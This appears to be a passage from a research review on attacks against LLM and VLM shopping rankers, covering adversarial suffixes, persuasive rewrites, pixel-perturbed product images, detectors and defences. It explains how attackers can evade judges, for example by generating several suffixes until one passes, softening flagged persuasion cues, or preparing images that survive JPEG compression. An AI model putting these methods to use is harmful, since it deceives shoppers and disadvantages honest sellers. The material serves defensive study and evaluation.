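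These results apply to an attacker who knows the model but not the prompt. Nimase and colleagues say the direct test of their explanation would be to prepare a gradient attack on the deployed prompt, or on many prompts at once, but they did not run it. A seller rarely knows a shop's prompt but can see where its own product appears, and TAP uses this kind of feedback. Getting it from a live shop would mean changing the listing dozens of times.

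### The same texts, scored twice

To measure how the test itself affects the results, Nimase and colleagues ran StealthRank's published code unchanged and scored the resulting texts on Llama-3.1-8B in two ways. The table gives the normalised rank gains.

| Dataset | StealthRank's own script | GEO-Bench protocol | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| STSData | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.40 |
| Ragroll | 0.43 | 0.16 | −0.27 |
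| LLM Rank Optimizer | 0.26 | 0.04 | −0.22 |
| C-SEO Bench | 0.08 | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| RewriteToRank | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| **Mean** | **0.25** | **0.05** | **−0.20** |

StealthRank's published result is reproducible, but only with its original script. Tang and colleagues reported an average final place of 1.46 for Llama on STSData. From an average starting place of 5.5, that is a gain of 4.04/9 = 0.45, close to the 0.43 obtained here with the same script.

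The choice of data also mattered. Tang and colleagues published results for Ragroll and STSData, the two datasets on which StealthRank does best with its own script. On RewriteToRank, StealthRank gained almost nothing under either script.

The scripts differ in at least four ways:

- StealthRank's script wraps the prompt in the chat template of Llama 2, an older model. A chat template is the set of markers that separate instructions, request and answer. GEO-Bench uses Llama 3.1's own template.
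- The two scripts lay out the list of products differently.
- They word the shopper's request differently.
- GEO-Bench takes the median over ten product orders.

Nimase and colleagues did not change these factors one at a time, so their data cannot show which of them caused the fall. The template may matter less than it seems, because new StealthRank suffixes prepared with the correct template gained 0.031, less than the 0.051 gained by the original texts.

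*Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* had already reported a similar fall on STSData, using shuffled lists and ten random seeds. With no attack, a target's expected average rank is 5.5. StealthRank's targets on Llama ranked, on average, 5.20 for cameras, 6.68 for books and 7.34 for coffee machines. The paper attributes the earlier high scores to scripts that always put the target last in the input. Tang and colleagues say instead that the target was last only during preparation, and the rescoring in GEO-Bench doesn't show which account is right.

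RAF's gain also shrank, from about 0.20 in its original test to 0.02 on STSData in GEO-Bench. In the original test, its targets on the same three lists finished at an average place of 3.69. This comparison is less direct than the one for StealthRank because Nimase and colleagues prepared new suffixes with the corrected template.

These studies come from overlapping teams. Yue Zhao and Xiyang Hu co-wrote StealthRank, MGEO and GEO-Bench, and Hu also worked on RAF. They had no obvious reason to make their own earlier methods look weak, which makes the rescoring more believable. Because of the overlap, a replication by an unconnected group would add more than another test by the same one.

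### What a test with images would need

GEO-Bench contains no pictures, and its rankers read only text. A comparable test of image attacks would need the same shuffled orders and unseen prompts, and several VLMs. Researchers would also need to resize and compress the pictures as a shop does, and ask people whether they notice the edits. The table shows how far the two most detailed image studies met these requirements.

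| Control | Du and colleagues | Seip and Hein |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled orders | None reported | Target in all five positions, among competitors not used in preparation |
| Unseen prompts | None reported | Four other system prompts and four wordings of the request |
| Several VLMs | One | Four open models, four fine-tuned versions and two commercial models |
| Resizing and compression | None reported | JPEG compression and blurring |
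| Human viewers | None reported | A limit of 8/255 on pixel changes in place of a test |

Du and colleagues made each product the target in turn, which evens out the starting ranks. This doesn't replace shuffling the input order, because each product was still tested in only one position.

Seip and Hein prepared separate pictures for each of the four open models, so their main results show that the method works on several models. Their tests on fine-tuned and commercial models show how well a finished picture transfers. They also found that an attacker who allows for JPEG compression while preparing a picture recovers much of the effect that compression removes. A test that only compresses finished pictures would therefore understate how strong the attack can be.

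The other image studies used some of these controls. Kang and colleagues showed TRAP's pictures in random order, and Jiang and colleagues tried CPS on four models. Qian and Kang tested their price attack on open and commercial models, but with the page layout and the item's position known in advance. Cherep and colleagues tested nine VLMs and 154 people. The people said which picture they preferred, which doesn't show whether they noticed an edit.

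A human check also needs unedited listings for comparison. Tang and colleagues collected 183 judgements in which people found StealthRank's texts more fluent and less manipulative than those of Kumar and Lakkaraju. Both sets of texts were attacks, and Kumar and Lakkaraju's were mostly gibberish, so the judgements don't show whether a shopper would mistake a StealthRank text for an honest description.

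Error margins should account for the fact that targets on the same list share a request and competitors, so their results are not independent. Nimase and colleagues do this by resampling whole lists. MGEO's roughly 100 targets come from ten product categories, so its evidence is closer to ten independent observations than to a hundred.

Seip and Hein tested AgentAttack and TRAP in their own shop, where the attacks did no better than clean pictures. This is the nearest equivalent to the StealthRank rescoring, but Seip and Hein made new pictures for their own products, so the drop from the published gains could come from the pictures as well as from the test. Scoring the same finished pictures in both the original set-up and theirs would separate the two.

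MGEO would be easy to retest in this way. The system prompt that Du and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B is identical to the one in GEO-Bench, so only the request, the layout and the order of the products would need to change. If MGEO lost as large a share of its gain as StealthRank did, its gain would shrink from 2.25 places to 0.45. Pixel changes may survive a change of prompt better than suffixes do, though. On Qwen3-VL, Seip and Hein's pictures worked as well with two new reasoning prompts as with the one used to prepare them, and lost only 12.5 points with the two prompts that asked only for an action.

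## Detecting manipulated listings

A platform can check listings for signs of manipulation and remove or demote the suspicious ones. On test sets, text detectors distinguish most of the effective attacks from honest descriptions. But a platform has to keep false alarms rare, and at settings strict enough to do that, several effective edits go undetected. Altered pictures are harder to spot. When Jiang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 that one of eight items had been manipulated, it picked the right one only 26% of the time, even though the attack had changed both the picture and the description.

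### What each text filter looks for

A *perplexity filter* flags text that a language model predicts poorly. It works well against suffixes that an attack has built token by token. Nimase and colleagues compared the perplexity of each edited description with that of the original. Kumar and Lakkaraju's suffixes raised it ninefold, StealthRank's fourfold and RAF's by 56%. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) and the six strongest rewriting styles lowered it, in one case to 36% of the original. A perplexity filter would therefore be less likely to flag these edits than the honest descriptions they replaced.

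A *keyword list* flags descriptions that contain words or phrases typical of promotion. The list in GEO-Bench has 24 words, such as "best" and "must", and 54 phrases, such as "top rated". This method takes little compute but ignores context, so it would flag a first-aid kit because "first" is on the list. It flagged 6% of the unedited descriptions overall, but 20% in the dataset that includes books, news and web pages, where the listed words are more common.

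Nimase and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B as an *LLM judge*, asking it whether a description contained content meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer. The score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes", and the shop flags every description that scores above a chosen threshold.

### What gets past the filters

Nimase and colleagues set the judge's threshold so that it flagged 6% of unedited descriptions, the same share that the keyword list flagged. They then replaced each flagged edit with the original text and measured how much of the attack's gain was left. The table gives normalised rank gains on Llama-3.1-8B. The last column gives the results with both filters, which together flag 10% of unedited descriptions.

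| Edit | Flagged by the judge | Gain without a filter | Gain left after the judge | After the keyword list | After both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| StealthRank suffixes | 100% | 0.031 | 0.000 | −0.005 | 0.000 |
| RAF suffixes | 55% | 0.026 | −0.002 | 0.000 | −0.003 |
| TAP, written by Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | 0.179 | 0.074 | 0.098 | 0.054 |
| TAP, written by Qwen2.5-14B | 22% | 0.177 | 0.136 | 0.095 | 0.081 |
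| Rewrite: all styles combined ("Content Improvement") | 31% | 0.125 | 0.108 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Rewrite: quotations | 76% | 0.105 | 0.020 | 0.042 | 0.007 |
| Rewrite: statistics | 74% | 0.090 | 0.021 | 0.071 | 0.022 |
| Rewrite: authoritative tone | 10% | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.043 |

The judge removed all the gain from the gradient suffixes. It flagged only 55% of RAF's suffixes, but the ones it missed did not help their products on average. With the combined rewrites, the judge mostly flagged edits that had failed. Removing 31% of the combined rewrites reduced the gain by only 14%, and the judge missed more than 90% of those that had moved a product into first place.

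The two versions of TAP improved rankings equally, but the judge flagged far fewer of the suffixes written by Qwen2.5-14B. The judge is also Qwen2.5-14B, so it may be less likely to flag text that resembles its own. Testing the same suffixes with a judge from another model family would show whether this explains the difference.

The keyword list catches different edits. It flagged 74% of the combined rewrites but only 19% of those that added statistics. Using both filters leaves every rewrite with little gain but flags one honest description in ten. The Qwen-written TAP suffixes still gain 0.081, or about 0.7 places on a list of ten.

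### Why a high AUROC can hide these misses

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen manipulated description scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The judge's AUROC was 0.91 for the combined rewrites and 0.88 for the Qwen-written suffixes. These figures give a much better impression of the judge than its detection rates, which were 31% and 22% respectively.

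Suppose a judge gives 90% of honest descriptions a score of 0.1 and the other 10%, which are unusually enthusiastic, a score of 0.8. It gives 70% of manipulated descriptions 0.5 and the other 30% 0.9. A random manipulated description then outscores a random honest one with probability

$$0.3\times1+0.7\times0.9=0.93.$$

However, a shop that wants to flag at most 6% of honest descriptions has to set the threshold above 0.8, where the judge catches only 30% of the manipulated ones. The AUROC gives equal weight to every pair of one honest and one manipulated description, but the threshold depends on the few honest descriptions with the highest scores.

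Differences between the datasets in GEO-Bench add to the problem. Nimase and colleagues calculated the AUROC within each dataset and averaged the results, but they applied a single threshold to all five. A threshold set to flag 5% of the original descriptions in the other four datasets flagged 43% of those in STSData. A shop may therefore need a separate threshold for each kind of product.

### How many flags are right

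Even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms when manipulation is rare. Suppose 100 of a shop's 10,000 listings are manipulated and the judge catches 60 of them, the rate for the Llama-written TAP suffixes. With a false-positive rate of 6%, it also flags 594 of the 9,900 honest listings. Only 60 of its 654 flags, or 9%, are right. In general, if a share $\pi$ of listings is manipulated, the judge catches a share $r$ of these and it flags a share $f$ of the honest ones, then

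$$\text{share of flags that are right}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}.$$

If 1,000 of the 10,000 listings were manipulated, the same judge would flag 600 of them and 540 honest ones, so 53% of its flags would be right. The detection experiments don't measure how common manipulation is in real shops. A shop could estimate its own rate by having people check a random sample of listings.

Reviewing 654 listings to find 60 manipulated ones may be worthwhile, but automatically demoting all 654 is harder to justify. If the judge has a false-positive rate of 6% and its errors are independent, it has a 46% chance of flagging at least one product on a shortlist of ten honest ones. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the chance falls to 10%.

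### Looking for persuasion

A judge might raise fewer false alarms if it looks for particular techniques instead of a general intent to influence. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, had GPT-4o-mini score each listing from 0 to 1 on five persuasion devices:

- **authority**, such as a pile of certifications and expert endorsements
- **social proof**, such as "everyone is switching"
- **urgency**, such as "only 3 left"
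- **comparative claims** that run down competitors
- **guided narrative**, which leads the reader step by step to a verdict

The prompt also describes ordinary uses that should score low, such as a plain "4.3 stars, 500 ratings". The judge doesn't assess whether claims are true.

If $s_j$ is the score for device $j$, $w_j$ is its weight and $m$ is the highest of the five scores, the overall score is

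$$S=\max\Big(\sum_j w_js_j,\;b(m)\Big),\qquad b(m)=0.5+0.6\,(m-0.65)\ \text{ for } m\ge0.65,$$

and $b(m)$ is zero for lower values of $m$. The system flags a listing when $S$ reaches 0.55. In one attack, an invented customer review for a car hose criticised rival hoses by name and ended with a recommendation. It moved the hose from tenth place to first. The judge gave it 0.9 for guided narrative, 0.8 for comparative claims and 0 for the rest. The weighted sum was only 0.34, but $b(0.9)=0.65$, so the system flagged it. Since the judge scores in steps of 0.1, a single device at 0.8 is enough for a flag. At 0.7 it isn't, because $b(0.7)=0.53$.

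Two checks that need less compute support the judge. One looks for the least predictable stretch of ten tokens, and the other looks for listings that seem unusually relevant, for example because they are crowded with search terms and specifications. The system moves flagged listings to the bottom of the ranking and records the reason.

Yu and colleagues tested the system on 1,152 attacks produced with CORE, Jin and colleagues' method that adds arguments or invented reviews. The system detected 89.6% of the arguments and 96.2% of the reviews, and it wrongly flagged 1.2% of 5,754 honest texts. The share of attacked items in the top three fell from 57% to 6.7%. In the example with 100 manipulated listings, these rates would give about 93 correct flags and 119 false ones, so 44% of the flags would be correct.

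In a smaller test, having a model paraphrase every listing before ranking blocked almost as many attacks as SCI-Defense. But it pushed 4.0% of honest items out of the top three, compared with 0.6% for SCI-Defense.

### Where persuasion detection fails

The CORE attacks were easy to recognise partly because they were long. Their median length was 4,444 characters, compared with 1,240 for honest texts. A filter that flagged listings longer than 3,437 characters caught 87% of the arguments and 80% of the reviews, with a false-positive rate of 1.1%.

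To separate persuasion from length, Yu and colleagues cut the attacks down to the length of honest descriptions. The length filter then did no better than chance, while the persuasion score still had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.96. But at the strict threshold, SCI-Defense missed 172 of the 197 shortened attacks that had moved their product into the top three. The shortened attacks put the product in the top three in about 18% of cases, down from 51%. An attacker can therefore avoid detection by keeping the text short, but the attack will succeed much less often.

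Detection also depended heavily on the type of attack.

| Added or rewritten text | Flagged by SCI-Defense |
|---|---:|
| Invented authority | 100% |
| Fake social proof | 100% |
| Invented quotations | 69.8% |
| Added citations | 12.7% |
| Added statistics | 2.7% |
| Authoritative tone | 2.1% |
| A list of every possible use and user | 0.8% |

The last kind of text contains no persuasion device, yet it raised the product's rank for 17.5% of requests. The judge also flagged none of 1,776 published StealthRank texts, though the perplexity check flagged 22%. GEO-Bench's judge flagged every StealthRank suffix and 74% of rewrites with added statistics. It had a higher false-positive rate, but the results probably differ mainly because the two judges check for different things. GEO-Bench's judge looks for any attempt to influence a ranking, while the first judge looks only for the five devices,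 which a garbled suffix or an invented number need not contain.

Recall was also much lower on web pages than on Amazon products, at 50% for arguments and 77% for reviews. GPT-4o-mini wrote the attacks, ranked the items and judged the texts, so the judge may have recognised its own style. GPT-4o made the same decisions on 98.9% of a sample, but it belongs to the same model family. Yu and colleagues also removed one component of the system after seeing test results, although their validation data supported the change. TopCited.ai, one of the organisations behind SCI-Defense, uses it commercially, so an independent test would be valuable.

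### When honest writing looks the same

Some edits that pass a detector may not deserve to be flagged. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) argues that optimisation and manipulation use the same methods but differ in intent. A rewritten page can keep the original facts, contain no instructions and read fluently, so fact checks, injection detectors and perplexity filters don't flag it. The rewrite mainly puts more emphasis on statistics, citations and confident wording. Good, honest pages also contain these features, so a filter that penalised them would penalise good pages too.

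Li and colleagues train the ranker to place rewritten pages lower and give the answering model guidance on which sources to use. They report that this reduced the average success rate of seven attacks on generated answers from 50.3% to 6.2%, while the model kept using 94.1% of the honest evidence.

Their argument applies to rewrites that stay faithful to the facts, but many of the statistics added in GEO-Bench were probably invented. A shop could catch these by comparing them with the manufacturer's data. Neither GEO-Bench's judge nor SCI-Defense's does this, and Yu and colleagues recommend adding such a check.

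### Asking the ranker to name suspicious products

A shop can also add a detection clause to the ranker's prompt, which avoids running a separate judge. *E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, 2025) asked rankers to put products with misleading or manipulative descriptions near the end of the list and to name them in a separate field. GPT-4.1 rewrote one listing among ten in 14 manipulative ways, with 200 requests for each. For four of the five rankers, the table shows how often each flagged the rewritten listing and how many places the listing gained on average. A negative number means that the listing fell.

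| Rewrite | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Open instruction to rank it first | 100% / −3.89 | 100% / −3.92 | 94% / −0.29 | 77% / +0.39 |
| Hidden instruction posing as a system prompt | 99.5% / −3.75 | 100% / −3.93 | 77% / +2.46 | 21% / +3.40 |
| Fabricated statistics | 97.5% / −3.27 | 100% / −1.61 | 63% / +1.70 | 60% / +1.75 |
| Style that language models prefer | 10% / +0.41 | 18% / +0.49 | 11% / +0.95 | 15% / +1.01 |

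GPT-5 and Claude flagged most open manipulation and moved it down. DeepSeek often flagged a listing but promoted it anyway. It failed to flag 23% of the hidden instructions. Even if each of those listings had risen from tenth place to first, they would have added only 2.1 places to the average rise. The actual average rise was 2.46 places, so the flagged listings must also have risen on average. A shop that uses such a clause should therefore act on the flagged products itself instead of trusting the ranker to demote them.

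The clause also led the rankers to flag text that Bagga and colleagues did not consider manipulative. As a control, they included a rewrite in a confident, authoritative style, and the five rankers flagged it in 33% to 55.5% of cases. An honest seller whose listing is written assertively could be penalised in the same way. To work out what share of the flags are correct, a shop would also need to know how often the rankers flag unedited listings.

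### Detecting altered pictures

The text filters described so far don't work on photographs. In *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences*, Jiang and colleagues tested whether GPT-4.1 could detect their CPS attack by telling it that exactly one of eight items was manipulated and asking which one.

| Manipulation | Correctly identified |
|---|---:|
| Random guess | 12.5% |
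| CPS, text only | 18.5% |
| CPS, image only | 20.0% |
| CPS, text and image | 26.0% |
| MPMA, praise in the product's name | 97.0% |
| MPMA, praise in the description | 98.0% |

The percentages are consistent with 200 trials each. If so, even 18.5% is 2.6 standard errors above chance, so the edits left some trace. The joint attack was the easiest version of CPS to detect, probably because GPT-4.1 had two kinds of evidence, but GPT-4.1 still flagged an honest seller's listing in 74% of those trials.

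Jiang and colleagues call this an upper bound on detection because a real platform wouldn't know that a page contained a manipulated item. The bound applies only to this model and prompt. A detector designed to find altered pixels might do better, since GPT-4.1 had no specialised tools for examining them.

*VALD* (2026) proposes such a detector for VLMs, which requires no training. A quick check first passes most clean pictures. The rest go through a slower defence that makes small changes to the picture while preserving its content, then checks the model's responses to the different versions for inconsistencies. If the picture really shows a mop, the model should still identify one after each change, but a false identification caused by precisely chosen pixel values may disappear. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) also uses a model's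 responses to identify altered pictures.

This approach could help against some attacks on shopping agents. In Seip and Hein's test, for example, an agent said a shirt had a built-in keyboard. If that description changed when the shop cropped the picture slightly, that would be a warning. CPS could be harder to catch because it prepares its changes on many random crops. *VALD* acknowledges that its method can accept an error as correct if the same error appears in every version. The method's quick first check can also let altered pictures through, and the risk increases as it passes more pictures.

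The main results for *VALD* measure the accuracy of a model's answers, so they can't show how well *VALD* would protect a ranking. A seller's altered picture may still look like a lamp to the model while gaining a slight advantage over other lamps. A test for shops would need altered and unaltered product photographs, a fixed false-positive rate and a measure of the rank gain left after filtering, as GEO-Bench provides for text. Caution is also warranted because the edited-image detector that Liang and colleagues tried missed almost all of their false photographs.

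### Attackers who know about the detector

None of the attackers in GEO-Bench tried to evade the judge, and Nimase and colleagues warn that its detection rates may therefore be optimistic. An attacker with a copy of the judge could write several suffixes that raise the rank and use one that passes. If the judge flags each suffix with a probability of 60%, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five passes is

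$$1-0.6^5=0.92.$$

Suffixes for the same product tend to resemble one another, so the real chance is probably lower. But a detector that catches most individual attempts may still fail against an attacker who can try repeatedly.

Bagga and colleagues tested an attacker who receives such feedback. An optimiser revised the rewriting instructions over six rounds, using flag rates and rank changes from four rankers. One set of instructions initially asked for extreme superlatives, and all five test rankers flagged every resulting listing. After optimisation, they flagged between 0% and 7.1% of the listings. On GPT-5, the average rank change went from a loss of 4.14 places to a gain of 0.52, although the optimiser had never queried that model.

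The final instructions were to write neutral, factual prose without exaggeration. Bagga and colleagues conclude that the clause pushes sellers towards real improvements. This is plausible, but a low flag rate doesn't prove that the rewrites are true, because the optimiser selected for text that the rankers would not flag. Three volunteers rated 100 rewrites for faithfulness and gave them an average of 91 out of 100, but those rewrites came from instructions optimised without the goal of avoiding detection. Having volunteers rate the evasive rewrites would test the conclusion more directly.

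Keeping the judge secret helps to some extent. When Shereen and colleagues altered pages to fool one judge, other judges were no easier to fool. But a shop also owes honest sellers an explanation when it demotes them, and the explanation can help attackers. If SCI-Defense reports that comparative claims triggered a flag, the seller can soften them until their score drops from 0.8 to 0.7 and the listing passes. A shop could slow this trial and error by limiting how often a seller may change a listing. Yu and colleagues have not yet fully tested SCI-Defense against an attacker who knows its scoring rules.

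## Making the ranker harder to move

A shop that fails to spot a manipulated listing can still reduce its effect. It can clean up the picture before the ranker processes it, use a model that reacts less to small pixel changes, or limit how far one edit can move an item. In Seip and Hein's mock shop, JPEG compression cut the average selection rate of altered pictures from 87.2% to 22.6%, close to the 20.8% for clean ones. When the attack accounted for compression, the rate rose to 41.3%. Most tests of image defences use captioning or question answering, and none of those described below uses a VLM that writes out a ranked list.

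### Compression, blurring and noise

JPEG compression splits a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns, from smooth to very fine. It then rounds the strength $c$ of each pattern to a multiple of a step $s$:

$$\hat c=s\cdot\mathrm{round}(c/s).$$

With a step of 20, strengths of 43 and 49 both round to 40, so an attack that raises the strength from 43 to 49 has no effect. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, so changes that alternate from one pixel to the next largely cancel out.

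Seip and Hein applied both methods, and random noise, to finished pictures. The table gives selection rates under the reasoning prompt they had used to prepare the pictures.

| Processing | Qwen3-VL | GLM-4.6V | Kimi-VL | EvoCUA | Mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 93.3% | 82.5% | 97.7% | 75.4% | 87.2% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 26.3% | 24.8% | 28.3% | 32.4% | 28.0% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 21.6% | 22.2% | 19.2% | 27.5% | 22.6% |
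| Weak blur | 58.1% | 55.1% | 87.5% | 59.1% | 65.0% |
| Strong blur | 25.1% | 23.6% | 22.3% | 29.8% | 25.2% |
| Noise of about 2 levels per pixel value | 83.5% | 60.5% | 94.9% | 66.2% | 76.3% |
| Noise of about 8 levels per pixel value | 20.6% | 24.4% | 19.3% | 27.8% | 23.0% |
| JPEG, quality 75, with an attack prepared for it | 53.3% | 32.4% | 34.4% | 45.1% | 41.3% |

Rounding gives an attacker no usable gradient, so for the last row Seip and Hein prepared the pictures using a smooth approximation of JPEG. The attacker can then look for changes large enough to survive the rounding. In the example above, raising the strength from 43 to 51 would change the rounded value from 40 to 60.

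On average, this adaptation regained only 18.7 of the 64.6 points lost, or 29%, although Seip and Hein write that it recovers much of the loss. On Qwen3-VL it regained 44%. Compression therefore still helped against this attack, though a better adaptation might regain more. Qian and Kang report that their price attack kept a high success rate even under strong compression. They randomly resize and pad the page while preparing the attack, which may favour changes that don't depend on exact pixel values.

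Shrinking a picture also averages neighbouring pixels, so going from 1,000 pixels square to 286 merges about 12 old pixels into each new one. Seip and Hein did not test this effect. An attacker who knows the final size can prepare the changes at that size.

This processing also alters pictures that nobody has tampered with. JPEG compression at quality 75 changed some pixel values by as much as 101 levels, and strong blur by as much as 167, while the attack changed none by more than 9. Such large changes probably occur at sharp edges, including the edges of letters. Seip and Hein did not measure how much the processing hurt the agents' performance on ordinary tasks, but they warn that it could make small text harder to read. A shop can limit the damage by compressing only the product pictures, whereas an agent that compresses its whole screenshot also degrades the text of the prices.

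Random noise has an advantage over JPEG because the attacker can't know its exact values in advance. The usual response is to prepare changes $\delta$ that work on average over many samples of noise $\eta$:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[L(x+\delta+\eta)\big].$$

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested noise on LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM from 2023, against an attack that used this kind of averaging to spoil captions and answers. Noise still restored much of the model's performance, with little effect on clean pictures. It also moved the altered pictures' features closer to those of the originals, raising their cosine similarity from 0.53 to 0.71. However, Malik and colleagues say that this benefit does not hold against an attacker who fully knows the defence.

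### Redrawing the picture with a diffusion model

*Diffusion purification* adds noise to an image to drown out an attack's pixel changes, then uses an image-generating model to remove the noise. The result should resemble the picture before the attack. The noise has to be strong enough to drown out the attack without destroying real detail.

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, adjust the amount of noise for each picture. Their method, DiffCAP, mixes the picture $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

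$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

and lowers $\alpha_t$ in small steps, so that the share of noise grows. After each step, it compares the new embedding with the previous one. Once their cosine similarity reaches 0.96, DiffCAP stops adding noise and the diffusion model cleans the picture. The idea is that an embedding produced by an attack changes quickly under noise, while one based on the picture's real content is more stable.

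The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5 with a budget of 8/255. The caption score measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100. The last column shows results under an attack designed to get around DiffCAP.

| Task | Clean, no defence | Clean, DiffCAP | Attacked, no defence | Adapted attack, DiffCAP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Captions | 125.9 | 122.2 | 11.3 | 114.9 |
| General questions | 74.3% | 69.9% | 23.4% | 66.9% |
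| Questions about text in the picture | 36.9% | 25.1% | 7.4% | 21.7% |

DiffCAP resisted an adapted attack far better than JPEG did in the mock shop, but the tasks and models differ. Its main drawback is that it reduced the model's accuracy on questions about printed text by about a third on clean pictures. A ranker that needs to read a brand or a size from a package could therefore make more mistakes on honest listings.

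Fu and colleagues also tested attacks prepared on CLIP, which are closer to what a seller without the ranker's weights could do. The attacks were designed to make another VLM, MiniGPT-4, describe something else. Without a defence, the similarity between its answers and the attacker's text averaged 0.73. DiffCAP lowered this to 0.47, compared with 0.42 for clean pictures. But this test would not reveal a small remaining preference for one product over another.

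Purification took about 1.1 seconds per picture on an Nvidia A100, compared with 2.3 seconds for an earlier method, DiffPure. Seip and Hein consider such a delay prohibitive for an agent that processes a new screenshot at every step. A shop could avoid the delay by purifying each picture once, when the seller uploads it. Purifying a billion pictures, about the size of Alibaba's catalogue, would take about 13 days on 1,000 A100s.

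The shop could then give its ranker the purified copies and show the sharper originals to shoppers. That would protect the shop's own ranking but not an outside agent, which uses the original pictures on the page.

### Training the vision encoder on altered pictures

*Adversarial training* prepares a model for attacks by attacking it during training. For each picture, the developer first searches for the pixel changes that do the most harm, then updates the model to resist them. *Robust CLIP* (2024) applied this to CLIP's image encoder with a method called FARE. If $E_0$ is the original encoder and $E_\theta$ the new one, FARE solves

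$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_x\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\lVert E_\theta(x+\delta)-E_0(x)\rVert^2.$$

The new encoder learns to give an altered picture the same embedding that the old encoder gave the clean picture. A developer can therefore replace the old encoder in a finished VLM without retraining the rest of the model. *Sim-CLIP* (Hossain and Imteaj, 2024) used a related method that compares embeddings by cosine similarity.

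Staying close to the old embeddings is convenient, but Malik and colleagues argue that it limits robustness. They retrained LLaVA-1.5 around encoders that had been trained on captioned web images, with altered pictures used throughout. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) had already reported significant benefits from such encoders. The table shows averages for clean pictures and for a strong attack with a budget of 8/255.

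| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | Captions: clean / attacked | Questions: clean / attacked | Text in pictures: clean / attacked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 / 1.1 | 54.5% / 0% | 42.9% / 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 / 13.0 | 48.5% / 14.2% | 31.0% / 5.7% |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 / 11.2 | 46.4% / 13.1% | 24.9% / 4.7% |
| Web-scale adversarial training | 96.1 / 41.6 | 51.9% / 25.9% | 39.0% / 16.4% |

The web-scale encoder did better than FARE and Sim-CLIP both with and without an attack. It also lost much less of the ability to read text, which matters for reading product packaging. But under attack, the model answered only half as many questions correctly as it did with clean pictures.

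Malik and colleagues then trained the rest of the VLM on altered pictures too. This raised accuracy under attack from 25.9% to 30.2% and lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 51.9% to 49.4%. When a VLM with the ordinary encoder got the same training, its caption score on clean pictures fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and its score under the strong attack was still zero. A developer who wants to protect a VLM this way therefore has to start with a robust encoder.

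These attacks tried to spoil the output in any way possible, whereas a seller wants one particular result. In a smaller test, Malik and colleagues tried to force specific captions. The attack almost always succeeded against the ordinary encoder and, at the full budget, usually succeeded against FARE. Their own models largely resisted it.

In the test closest to ranking, Qian and Kang report that robust encoders only partly reduced the success of their price attack. Adding Verify-then-Act brought the success rate below 10%, from about 80% without a defence, but reduced accuracy somewhat on clean pages. A separate check makes sense here because the attack drew the model's attention away from the price. In Qwen-VL, the share of attention on the price text fell from 28% to 11%. But checking a price limit would not help an agent choose among ten mops that all meet it.

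### Warnings in the prompt

Changing the prompt is the easiest defence to deploy. Seip and Hein tested two changes against PRAC. The first, an *instruction hierarchy*, tells the agent to follow the system prompt first, then the user, then instructions in images, and finally text from tools such as web pages. The second, a *reflection prompt*, asks the agent after it has chosen a product to reconsider whether that product is the best one visible.

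| Model | No defence | Instruction hierarchy | Reflection prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-VL | 93.3% | 91.9% | 66.6% |
| GLM-4.6V | 82.5% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| Kimi-VL | 97.7% | 97.5% | 93.5% |
| EvoCUA | 75.4% | 67.9% | 62.3% |

The hierarchy determines what a model does when instructions conflict, but PRAC's pictures contain no instructions. If a user asks for a good T-shirt and the agent picks one, the agent breaks no rule, even if a PRAC picture swayed its choice. The hierarchy might work better against visible words such as "Choose this product", but Seip and Hein did not test this.

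Reflection helped noticeably on Qwen3-VL and EvoCUA, but the selection rate for altered pictures stayed far above the rate for clean ones. The altered picture is still in the model's input during the second look and can attract attention again. Seip and Hein avoided asking "Are you sure?" in the reflection prompt because it could make the model assume its first answer was wrong. They don't report how often reflection changes a choice among unaltered products, so some of the improvement might come from the model switching its choice whether or not a picture was altered.

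Malik and colleagues found much the same with LLaVA-1.5. They told the model that the picture might be manipulated, told it that the picture was, or put random characters or sentences before the question. None of these changes helped much against a strong attack with the ordinary encoder, though they helped somewhat more with robust encoders.

### Limiting how far one listing can rise

A shop can also change how it turns the model's answers into a ranking, without changing the model itself. The measures below have not been tested against altered product pictures, so the estimates come from results obtained for other purposes.

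**Combining several rankers** should help if an edit affects only one of them. Suppose an agent buys a product when at least two of three models choose it. Qwen3-VL chooses a PRAC picture made for it in 80.8% of trials with action-only prompts. If the other two models still choose that picture 20% of the time, and the three choose independently, the agent buys the target product in about 30% of cases.

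But Seip and Hein also made pictures to attack three models at once. With the same prompts, Qwen3-VL chose these pictures in 73.5% of trials, GLM-4.6V in 62.0% and Kimi-VL in 76.1%. Under the same assumption, a majority vote would select the target in 79% of cases, more often than any single model. Voting could therefore make the attack more successful if the attacker has all the models. Keeping one of them private would help, as Shereen and colleagues found with secret judges.

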